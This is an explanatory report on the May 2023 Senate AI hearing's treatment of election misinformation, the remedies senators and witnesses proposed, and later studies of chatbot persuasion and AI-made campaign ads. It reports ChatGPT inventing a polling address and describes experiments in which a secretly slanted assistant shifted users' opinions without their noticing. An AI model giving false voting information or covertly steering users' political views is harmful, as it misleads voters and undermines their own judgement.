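# Election misinformation at the May 2023 Senate AI hearing, and the rules that followed

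## What the senators asked about elections, and what they were told

On 16 May 2023 the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law questioned three witnesses about artificial intelligence. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer at IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University known for criticizing current AI.

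ChatGPT was then less than six months old. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March, and Americans would elect a president the following year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), lists thirteen senators present, four from outside the subcommittee. They asked about jobs, songwriters' royalties, children's safety and armed drones, but they kept returning to elections. Hawley had named elections ahead of jobs and security in a statement before the hearing, quoted in Fortune (2023). The senators' focus on elections came partly from regret over social media. Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act when social media companies were young, and Chris Coons of Delaware said it had tried and failed to regulate them even after the harm they did in the last several elections.

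Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes by repeating that prediction. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the words are true, so a model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Engineers call these false statements hallucinations. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered image, video or audio recording of someone saying or doing something they did not.

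Election misinformation is any false or misleading claim about candidates, voting or results, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is the deliberate kind. People at the hearing used the two words loosely, but the same chatbot can produce either. It produces misinformation when it gets a polling place wrong by mistake, and disinformation when someone deliberately has it write ten thousand messages with the wrong polling place. Generative AI makes both cheaper to produce. A month later, the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry testified to another Judiciary subcommittee about cheap, realistic and persuasive content (*Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, 2023).

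### Predicting voters and steering them

Hawley opened his questions with a research paper that Chu, Andreas, Ansolabehere and Roy had posted about a month earlier. They reported that a language model adapted to a group's media diet could predict how that group would answer survey questions. Hawley wanted to know what would happen when somebody acted on such predictions. He reasoned that a company, a government, a campaign or a foreign power could learn what people think before asking them, and then "fine-tune strategies to elicit certain responses". He recalled earlier testimony to the committee that the ranking of Google's search results affects undecided voters in the last days of a campaign, and he thought language models would be far more powerful.

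This argument has a gap, because predicting what a group believes does not show which message would change that belief. Campaigns have also been buying predictions of opinion, in the form of polls, for generations. Low-cost predictions would let a campaign test hundreds of messages on simulated voters and drop the ones that fail. That would be an advantage only if simulated voters respond to persuasion as real ones do, and Hawley offered no evidence that they do.

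Altman told Hawley that this was "one of my areas of greatest concern" and widened the question from predicting opinion to the models' general ability to manipulate and persuade, including what he called one-on-one "interactive disinformation". Unlike a television advertisement, which gives every viewer the same message, a chatbot can respond to each reader's particular doubts, and can do so more cheaply than any team of canvassers. Altman said he was nervous because an election was coming and the models were improving.

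Altman was more hopeful about the public. He said people were fooled by Photoshopped pictures for a while, then learned that pictures might be Photoshopped, and that AI would be like that, "but on steroids". The comparison works better for pictures than for conversation. Someone who knows an image may be doctored can look for signs of doctoring, but a chatbot could persuade a voter using only well-chosen true statements. Altman seemed to recognize this, since he singled out interactivity as needing a combination of company restraint, regulation and public education.

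Later in the hearing, Altman gave another sign that he took persuasion seriously. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked him which capabilities should bring a model under the licensing scheme he favoured. Altman's first example was a model that can "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs". His next was a model that could help create novel biological agents.

Hawley had imagined somebody using a model to study voters and then influence them. Marcus told him the risk was worse, because the systems would manipulate people directly, "maybe not even intentionally", and those people might not notice. He cited a Wall Street Journal article from a few days before, with a headline about a chatbot altering the writer's political beliefs, and an unpublished paper reporting that opinionated language models change their users' views.

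Marcus explained that a model's output reflects the text it learned from, so a model trained on The Wall Street Journal would lean differently from one trained on The New York Times or Reddit. Outsiders could not tell how GPT-4 leaned because OpenAI had not disclosed its mix of training data. "I guess Sam knows," Marcus said, "but the rest of us do not." If Marcus was right, looking for foreign agents and dishonest campaigns would miss much of the problem, because influence would also come from ordinary use of a product whose makers were not trying to help any candidate.

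Hawley then said that Google, Meta and the other large platforms collect personal data on everyone. A model trained on one person's data, as well as on billions of data points about human behaviour, could work out what would grab that person's attention and draw a response, he said. He predicted "individual targeting of a kind we have never even imagined before". Altman agreed that this was a concern but said OpenAI had no "ad-based business model" and did not build profiles of its users. He said the company would even prefer that they used ChatGPT less, because it was short of the processors that run it. Other companies would use AI to predict which advertisements a person would like, he said, and he thought some already did.

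Marcus was less reassured. He said hypertargeted advertising was "definitely going to come" and that OpenAI was by then working for Microsoft, whose intentions he did not know. When Cory Booker of New Jersey later asked whether OpenAI would ever turn to advertising, Altman answered, "I wouldn't say never." He said advertising might be the only way for the company to reach some people, though he preferred subscriptions.

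OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. By late October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. It is less clear how closely the targeting resembles what Hawley described. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) stated in February that the company matched ads to the topic of a conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported in August that ads were chosen based on the current conversation and not past chats. Advertisers see only aggregate figures, and OpenAI keeps ads away from political topics. It also refuses political advertisements, though OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) makes that promise for "this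 cycle". ChatGPT carried no advertising in 2023, whereas its protection against Hawley's scenario now depends on a time-limited company policy.

### An invented polling place

Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, who chaired the Senate Rules Committee and led much of the Senate's work on election bills, had a more practical worry than Hawley's. She and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota. They mentioned long lines at Atonement Lutheran Church and asked where voters should go instead. ChatGPT's draft directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address Klobuchar described as completely fake.

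This was a single request, made when no election was under way, and nobody had posted the tweet. The address also looks like the filler people type into a blank form. But a volunteer might innocently make the same request on a busy election day, and the reply looked like a useful answer. Klobuchar expected "all kinds of misinformation" like this during the primaries, about polling places and election rules as well as candidates, and she asked Altman what he planned to do about it.

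Altman said that OpenAI was "quite concerned" about the effect on elections and hoped that industry and government could work together quickly. He then asked the senators to stop comparing ChatGPT with social media. He described ChatGPT as a tool that helps one person produce content more efficiently. That person can change the draft, check its accuracy or ask for another version before sharing it through social media or some other channel. He called this a "single-player experience" and argued that it needed a different response from social media.

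Altman then described OpenAI's existing safeguards. The model refused to generate some things, and the company had policies on use. He put the most emphasis on monitoring, saying OpenAI could detect someone generating many tweets like the one in Klobuchar's example, "even if generating one tweet is okay".

Monitoring for bulk production is a sensible defence against disinformation, because a propagandist who wants volume has to make many requests, and many requests from one source leave a pattern that the company can see. It does much less about errors like the wrong address in the Elm Street tweet. If a thousand voters each ask once where to vote and each get a wrong address, no account has done anything unusual. Refusals wouldn't help either, unless the model refused every question about polling places, because the requests are harmless.

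That left users to check the answers themselves. Altman had told Blumenthal earlier that users were "pretty sophisticated" and generally understood where mistakes were likely, but he worried that people might apply less and less judgement as the models improved. A voter in a hurry is unlikely to check carefully in any case. Altman also told Klobuchar, in answer to a question about local newspapers, that GPT-4's training had ended in 2021 and that the model was not a good way to find recent news. The same limit applies to polling places, which officials can move between elections.

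Klobuchar objected that OpenAI could police only its own product. She said other platforms would be "all spouting out fake election information", and she expected the problem to be much larger than Russian interference in past elections. She moved on to the subject of newspapers before Altman could reply.

OpenAI later addressed errors like the fake Elm Street polling address by giving ChatGPT better voting information. By October 2026, OpenAI said, ChatGPT was showing American users voting locations, deadlines and registration rules from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local election officials, along with links to official sources. The company still monitored for misuse and prohibited campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

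### Fabricated voices and pictures

Blumenthal had begun the hearing by playing a recording of an AI-generated imitation of his voice, which deplored "what happens when technology outpaces regulation" and went on to disinformation, bias and the loss of public trust. He then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate floor speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the text when asked how he would open the hearing.

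Blumenthal said some listeners might find this funny, but he had been thinking about what else the software could have produced, such as "an endorsement of Ukraine surrendering or Vladimir Putin's leadership". The demonstration was persuasive because it needed so little material, and every senator and almost any candidate for high office has hours of publicly available recorded speech. It was harmless because Blumenthal was in the room to correct the record within a minute. In a campaign, a recording that appears the night before a vote may influence voters before the candidate has time to deny it.

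Mazie Hirono of Hawaii had tried something similar. Her staff had asked for a speech in her style about the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision on abortion, and she thought the result was "really good". Altman had said that GPT-4 was more likely than comparable models to refuse harmful requests, and Hirono asked him which requests counted as harmful. He named violent content, encouragement of self-harm, and adult content.

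None of these concerns elections, and Hirono raised an example that does. She had seen a fake viral picture of New York police arresting Donald Trump. "Is that considered harmful?" she asked. She added that invented statements attributed to any senator might also not count as harmful under OpenAI's standard. Altman did not say whether the picture would count. He answered that generated images should carry a notice that they were generated, which would leave the picture in circulation.

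Marcus thought Hirono had found the central scientific difficulty. He said nobody knew how to build a system that understands harm in its full breadth. Developers collected and labelled examples, then had the system judge whether a new request resembled them. That method works fairly well for violent content because violent requests look much alike. But a picture of a politician in handcuffs could be satire, news or a lie, depending on whether the arrest happened and what the person posting it tells the audience. The request for the picture might not include either fact.

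In his opening statement, Marcus had also described a chatbot that accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. The more often such things happened, he said, "the more that anybody can deny anything", and a prominent lawyer had told him that defendants were starting to claim that legitimate evidence against them was made up. Marcus was talking about juries, but the point also applies to voters. A candidate caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, and people are more likely to believe that claim as they see more real deepfakes.

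None of the witnesses disputed that elections were at risk, though they disagreed about much else. Peter Welch of Vermont said he considered disinformation in many ways the biggest threat, because it affected the country's capacity to govern itself. When Blumenthal asked for the areas of highest risk, Montgomery named misinformation. Marcus made the broadest claim, that the new systems would create "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before" and that outsiders would use them to affect American elections. He thought scale separated this from ordinary political lying, and he later told Hawley that the law had no real framework for "wholesale misinformation", such as billions of false items produced by a foreign actor, as opposed to individual pieces.

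Those were predictions, and the evidence offered for them at the May 2023 hearing consisted of a cloned voice, a viral picture, a made-up address and a few recent papers and articles. Senator Josh Hawley nonetheless included most of them in the list of harms he read out in the second round of questions. The list, as the Senate Judiciary Committee printed it, covered generative AI "even in its current form": loss of jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of personal behaviour, manipulation of personal opinions, "and potentially the degradation of free elections in America". He qualified only the last item with "potentially". His office's release that day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put election integrity in its headline.

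## Labels, disclosure, lawsuits or licences: the remedies proposed

Almost everyone at the May 2023 hearing wanted more "transparency" or "disclosure", but they were asking for four different things.

| Remedy | What it requires | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction disclosure | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and not a person | Altman and Montgomery |
| Content label | A visible notice that AI made or altered a particular image, recording or text | Altman and Montgomery |
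| Model transparency | Disclosure by a developer of what a model learned from and how it performs in tests | Blumenthal, Marcus and Montgomery; Altman for test results |
| Political ad disclaimer | A legally required notice that a campaign advertisement used AI | Klobuchar |

Speakers moved between these remedies without saying so. Blumenthal proposed "nutrition labels" for AI models, based on tests by independent laboratories. He pointed to the accuracy test that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, already ran for face recognition systems. Marcus later used the same phrase for labels on misinformation itself. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023) covers interaction disclosure and model transparency in a single paragraph.

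The differences between these remedies matter in a case like the tweet ChatGPT wrote for Klobuchar's staff, which gave a fake polling place at 1234 Elm Street. Her staff knew they were using ChatGPT, so interaction disclosure would have changed nothing. A content label would have shown readers that AI wrote the tweet, but not that the address was fake. An ad disclaimer would not have applied, because the tweet was not an advertisement. Model transparency comes closest to addressing the error, since published tests could show how often a chatbot gets polling places wrong, but few voters would look up the results before asking where to vote.

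### Label it or ban it

Altman wanted people to know when they were talking to an AI and when content might have come from one. For pictures like Hirono's example, a fake image of Donald Trump being arrested, he thought it would be "a great policy" to make clear "in all contexts" when an image was generated. Hirono replied that Congress didn't need "an entire licensing scheme" for that, and Altman agreed.

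A label has a large advantage over a rule against harmful pictures, because nobody has to decide what is harmful or even what is true, only whether software produced the picture. Satire and smears can carry the same label and stay online. Labels also fit Altman's expectation that people would learn to doubt AI images as they had learned to doubt Photoshopped ones. People could learn this from a label before the picture had fooled anyone.

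But someone who fakes an arrest to swing an election has a strong reason to leave the label off. In May, Altman spoke of "requiring people to say" that an image was generated. He did not tell Hirono whether that duty should fall on the software company, the platform or the person posting. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) told the committee in June that OpenAI's terms of use already prohibited users from presenting its output as human work. He also listed content provenance (information about where a piece of content came from) among the subjects on which companies could make voluntary commitments before new laws took full effect.

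Enforcing a labelling rule also requires finding the fakes that lack a label. Marcus told Booker that scientists did not yet have the tools they would like to "detect and label misinformation" and would have to build them. Detecting misinformation differs from detecting AI output, since people also write false tweets and chatbots can write true ones. In his written answers, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) asked for mandatory watermarking, which puts a signal in a system's output that identifies where it came from. He wanted it mainly so that investigators could trace harm back to a company, whereas Altman's label was for the person looking at the picture.

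Klobuchar's bill was narrower and dealt with political advertisements. She had just introduced it with Booker and Michael Bennet of Colorado, and Yvette Clarke of New York had a version in the House. Because an advertisement has a sponsor who paid for it, a regulator would know whom to pursue, which makes an ad disclaimer easier to enforce than a label on every picture. But a disclaimer does nothing about fakes that people share for free. Klobuchar called advertisements "the tip of the iceberg" and said Congress would also have to act soon on false information about polling places and election rules, but she did not say what such a law should require.

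Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal said someone had referred to "banning outputs involving elections" and asked where else the witnesses would impose bans or especially strict rules. No earlier speaker in the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record had proposed an election ban, and no witness took up the idea. Montgomery repeated the need to know which content AI had generated, and Marcus discussed medical advice. A ban on election outputs would have stopped the Elm Street tweet, but also kept chatbots from giving voters the right address.

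### Rules for the model or rules for its use

Montgomery asked Congress to adopt what IBM calls precision regulation, which sets rules for particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than for the technology itself. In her written testimony, she compared AI to a wrench. People use wrenches to assemble desks and build airplanes, but the rules for desks and airplanes are not mainly about the wrench. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that recommends restaurants needs lighter rules than a system that helps decide who gets a loan.

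Coons asked Montgomery how this would work for elections, which he said all three witnesses had treated as one of the highest-risk cases. She answered that any algorithm used in that context should have to disclose information about its data and performance. She also wanted to start at once, through existing regulators, because designing a new agency could delay rules for risks already present. Coons objected that those regulators were short of resources and legal powers, and she agreed. When Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency, she added the danger of failing to hold companies responsible "today" for AI that spreads election misinformation.

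Hirono doubted that regulating AI by its use would work, because one tool can serve many purposes. She said someone could ask an AI system for a funny joke and ask the same system for "an election fraud kind of a situation". She was short of time and moved on without getting an answer.

The law could look at who is using the tool. A campaign that has a chatbot write to voters is using it in an election, whatever else the chatbot can do. But this doesn't help with Elm Street, because ChatGPT is a general product that is used for an election only while it answers a question about a polling place. If one such question is enough to bring in the election rules, every general chatbot has to follow them, and precision regulation becomes regulation of the model. Otherwise, the rules miss the case that worried Klobuchar.

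Montgomery supported some rules for models, including a requirement that developers disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. Marcus similarly wanted independent scientists to examine the training data, though he did not think the whole public needed to see it.

Marcus wanted the training data both to find out which way a model leaned politically and to check whether it contained the test questions. If it did, the model may have memorized the answers, and a good score reveals little about how it will handle new questions. This is a particular problem for elections, because candidates, deadlines and polling places keep changing.

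Marcus also wanted models reviewed before their mass release. When John Kennedy of Louisiana demanded specific rules in plain English, Marcus first proposed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. If a company was going to release a product to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". An agency would monitor models after release and could order a recall. In his written answers, he compared the process to clinical trials. A company would have to argue that its system was safe, and outside experts could demand more data. Small research releases might need only simple registration.

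This avoids Hirono's problem because the reviewers would look at the whole model rather than a single use, but they would also need to know what to measure. A drug trial can count the patients who recover and those who fall ill. Marcus did not say how many wrong polling places a chatbot would have to give, or how far it would have to shift users' opinions, to be kept off the market.

### A licence or a lawsuit

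Lindsey Graham of South Carolina wanted an agency that could license AI tools and take the licence away, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with power plants. Altman and Marcus agreed at once. Montgomery said she did not think a new agency was needed, though some tools might need a licence, and Graham told her he couldn't understand that. Booker later asked Montgomery whether she could imagine a need for a specialized, nimble agency, and she said she absolutely could.

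Altman told Hirono that he wanted licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's, but not for what models could do in 2023. Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest test was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred to test what the model can do, starting with persuasion.

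That example fits poorly with the rest of his testimony. If persuasion is the test, GPT-4 might already have needed a licence, given the worries he had shared with Hawley. Altman was answering without preparation, having asked to send Ossoff a more thoughtful reply, and he did not say how persuasive a model would have to be. His written answers in June again reserved licensing for future, more capable models. Fortune (2025) reported that when he next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that "ill-considered regulations" should not slow American AI down.

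Hawley had little faith in agencies. He said that for a hundred years the interests they were supposed to regulate had usually captured them. Marcus had warned Welch of the same danger, saying that big companies might accept a burden of paperwork that kept small competitors out but changed nothing else. Blumenthal, who favoured enforcement and had spent twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

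Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed a broad federal private right of action, which would let individuals sue over a harm without waiting for a regulator. It would allow class actions, and he specifically included people who had received election misinformation.

Altman was puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" Part of the confusion came from Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for content their users post. Altman had already told Graham that OpenAI did not claim that protection. He thought Section 230 was the wrong framework for AI and wanted a new one. Marcus gave a reason to treat chatbots differently from social networks: they generate content rather than reproduce it. But he warned that nobody knew for certain whether Section 230 applied. Hawley said Congress could easily settle the question by declaring that Section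 230 did not apply.

Removing a company's Section 230 defence would not in itself give anyone a case, because the injured person would still need a law that the company had broken. Hawley's private right of action was meant to supply one, and he was right that these are separate steps. Altman said in general terms that companies could already be sued under other laws, but he did not identify one that would cover a voter given a wrong address.

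Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts were slower than Congress, and Marcus said that in some ways he did. Hawley's better argument was that companies change their behaviour when they fear a lawsuit, and he asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Marcus said he was not asking to rule out litigation, but he thought existing law was poorly suited to misinformation produced in bulk.

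A voter whom a chatbot sent to Elm Street could prove harm in court more easily than one whose opinion shifted after reading hundreds of fake posts. The first voter could produce the chatbot's answer with the false address, and perhaps proof of a missed vote. The second might never find out that the posts were fake, and could hardly show which one had changed their mind. In June Marcus proposed making companies responsible when people use their tools for the "widespread, automatized production of harmful misinformation". His proposal addresses the scale of the problem better than individual lawsuits do, but someone would still have to trace the material to a particular company's model, which is why he paired it with watermarks and licences.

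Blumenthal then suggested to Montgomery that a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harm, fitted Hawley's idea of a private right of action. "Yes, that's exactly right," she answered. Less than three weeks later, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023) set out IBM's recommendations, which included enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action". IBM wanted companies to answer for election misinformation, but it did not want to give voters a new right to sue them and saw no need for a new liability framework. It also wanted federal law to override state laws on similar concerns. Montgomery may have meant in May to endorse only the duty of care.

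### The argument that no witness made

None of the three witnesses argued at the hearing that new rules might restrict lawful political speech. Neither "First Amendment" nor "free speech" appears in the printed transcript of the almost three-hour hearing. Ossoff raised constitutional questions, but his example was whether police could get a search warrant based on an AI prediction. Altman mentioned free speech only in writing, in June, when he warned that overly strict liability could lead companies to censor or restrict what their tools offer.

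Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Ari Cohn, free speech counsel at the think tank TechFreedom, made the argument in full at a hearing Klobuchar chaired on 27 September 2023 (Senate Rules Committee, *AI and the Future of Our Elections*, 2023). But when Klobuchar asked whether AI posed at least some risk to elections, all five witnesses, including Chilson and Cohn, appeared to agree that it did (Maryland Matters, *Senators warn that AI could disrupt upcoming elections*, 2023).

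In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*, Chilson (2023) began with the difficulty of defining AI. He described an imaginary campaign team making an advertisement. The manager gets ideas from ChatGPT and translates the script into Spanish and Hmong with Google Translate. The camera uses algorithms to find faces and steady the picture, and an editor uses software to replace overhead power lines with blue sky. None of this deceives anyone about a candidate, but Klobuchar's bill would have required a disclaimer on advertisements with images or video made "in whole or in part" with generative AI, and Chilson thought it could cover every political advertisement. He argued that a notice on every advertisement is useless to viewers and, in a small online advertisement, takes space from the political message.

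Chilson objected more strongly to a second bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. It would have treated an AI-altered advertisement as deceptive if it gave a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the original material, even if the result was true. He called it an "incumbent protection act" because newcomers would lose cheap AI tools, while well-funded campaigns could still pay people to edit by hand.

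The objection about ubiquitous notices applies even more strongly to Altman's proposal, which would have labelled generated images everywhere, not just in advertisements. But it may be more an argument for better drafting than against disclaimers. Chilson himself pointed to Google's new rule for political advertisers, which requires disclosure of synthetic content that gives a false picture of real or realistic-looking people or events. Google exempts edits that don't affect an advertisement's claims, so replacing power lines with blue sky would need no notice. A law could draw a similar line, but the government would then be deciding which edits matter in a political message, and unlike Google, it is bound by the First Amendment.

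In remarks TechFreedom published before the hearing, Cohn said that political speech has the highest level of First Amendment protection, whether or not it is made with AI. Chilson agreed, and preferred laws against deception that apply regardless of the technology used. His model was the FTC's test for commercial advertising, which is based on whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. He conceded that this test would be unconstitutional for political advertisements, which left him with defamation law and the rules that private companies set for themselves. Defamation law can punish malicious lies about a candidate, including a damaging deepfake, but it offers little to a voter sent to a false polling address such as 1234 Elm Street, because the falsehood damages nobody's reputation.

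## Did the fears and the remedies hold up?

In May 2023 the senators and witnesses had only a few papers on AI and political opinion. Researchers have since run persuasion experiments with more than 100,000 people, and the results support the basic fear that chatbots can change political views. They give less support to Hawley's account of how this would happen, and none of the experiments shows that a chatbot has changed an election result.

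### Predicting opinion and changing it

The paper Hawley cited dealt only with prediction. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues started with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words and is older and weaker than GPT-4. They trained separate copies on a week of coronavirus news from CNN, Fox News, The New York Times or NPR, then turned survey questions into sentences with a gap. In one, the model had to fill the gap with "necessary" or "unnecessary" to describe closing most businesses. If the Fox News copy was more likely than the original BERT to choose "necessary", the researchers predicted that more of the Fox News audience would give that answer.

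The scores had a correlation of 0.458 (1 would be a perfect match) with the answers Americans gave in national surveys. For questions about consumer confidence, the correlation was only 0.104. The scores were a rough forecast for large groups, and nobody in the study tried to change anyone's opinion.

In later experiments, giving a chatbot information about a person did little to make it more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, gave some chatbots information about each participant, including initial views and, in some versions, age, gender and party. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized AI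 messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal data may still help a campaign decide whom to contact, which these experiments did not test.

Marcus cited *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two thirds wrote with help from GPT-3, which suggested ways to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set it to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Few participants noticed the slant, and even when the assistant disagreed with them, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

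The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant and chose a topic on which few people have fixed views. The experiment therefore shows what a slanted assistant can do, but it did not measure how much ordinary chatbots slant.

### Chatbots against advertisements and debaters

Two months before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), there were 2,306 participants, and they knew the AI would try to persuade them.

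*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. When asked how they would vote if the election were that day, people who had talked to the pro-Harris model were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model.

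David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", although the shift towards Harris was about four times what earlier studies had found for traditional advertisements. Chatbots moved opposing voters much more, by about 10 points, in experiments with 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. American opinions of Harris and Trump may have been harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that the effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the model argued about a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs.

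The study by Hackenburg and colleagues was far larger and dealt with policy. 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, and a typical version of the chatbot moved their agreement by 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which supports Altman's concern about "interactive disinformation". Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use stories or moral appeals.

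Chatbots' persuasiveness relative to ordinary campaigning has changed quickly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements in two experiments with 10,417 Americans. Newer models did better in two more experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). A chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. Some of that gap may come from the extra time and attention a chat demands, since the typical chatbot wrote 614 words and the video lasted a minute at most.

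Chatbots have also been more persuasive than skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In text chats about British policy, AI moved opinions 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had researched the issues in advance.

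The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

### From a paid survey to a campaign

The people in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, mostly for pay. A campaign has to find voters who will give it ten minutes. Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of finding them in their 2025 study, and estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They still concluded that traditional campaigning was much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more television time but can't easily buy more conversations.

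The effects also fade. About a third of the shift in the American election experiment remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the study with the debaters again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect by November, but the effect of one in the last week of a campaign would need to last only a few days.

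Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition.

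In an election, the equivalent would be higher turnout among a candidate's own supporters. Lin and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in the United States, where each model made its candidate's supporters say they were 2 to 3 points more likely to vote. But these supporters only stated an intention, and signing a petition takes less effort than going to a polling place.

Reaching people is less of an obstacle to the kind of influence Marcus described. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, so if one of those chatbots were slanted, it would already have an audience.

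### AI in the 2024 and 2026 campaigns

The best-known American deepfake of 2024 was a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, which Biden won anyway. About six months before the 2026 midterms, Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told PolitiFact that AI-generated content was already certain to play a bigger role than in 2024, but that its impact "remains to be seen".

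Shelley was right about the amount. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of AI-made advertisements in May 2026. It found 33, and *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) put spending on them at $19.7 million or more. *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) reported at least 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them. In early October, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, with Erika Franklin Fowler, 2026) gave much the same figures. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reported a newer count of 220 advertisements, most of them from Republicans, and $137 million in spending by 11 October.

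The researchers find these advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, so they miss some. They also broadened the search between May and September to include AI visuals that are not deepfakes, which probably explains part of the increase. For scale, the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put total spending on political advertisements at almost $3 billion by 9 August.

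Many of the advertisements carried no notice that AI had made them, and Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, found that state laws had not stopped this. However, the Wesleyan list can't give a reliable disclosure rate, because searching for disclaimers favors advertisements that have them.

Jon Ossoff, who had questioned Altman about licensing in 2023, was one of the targets. A group aligned with Senate Republicans ran deepfakes of him getting beauty treatments. It didn't disclose the use of AI, and Georgia law didn't require it to. In Michigan, another group ran an advertisement with a fabricated family photograph of the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and a fabricated scene of him playing a board game with a "Death to America" card. That advertisement disclosed its use of AI both on screen and aloud.

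These cases differ from what the witnesses had predicted. Marcus had spoken of outsiders producing lies at enormous scale, but the sponsors here were American campaigns and political groups, and they ran a few hundred advertisements rather than billions of posts. The October figures average about $620,000 per advertisement, so sponsors still had to pay to reach voters even though production was cheap.

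The counts also don't measure the effect on votes. Vargiu and Nai estimated that political advertising in general realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, and there is no obvious reason AI-generated pictures would increase that effect. A fabricated scene could do more damage if viewers took it for real footage, but we can't tell from spending figures how many did.

### False claims and company safeguards

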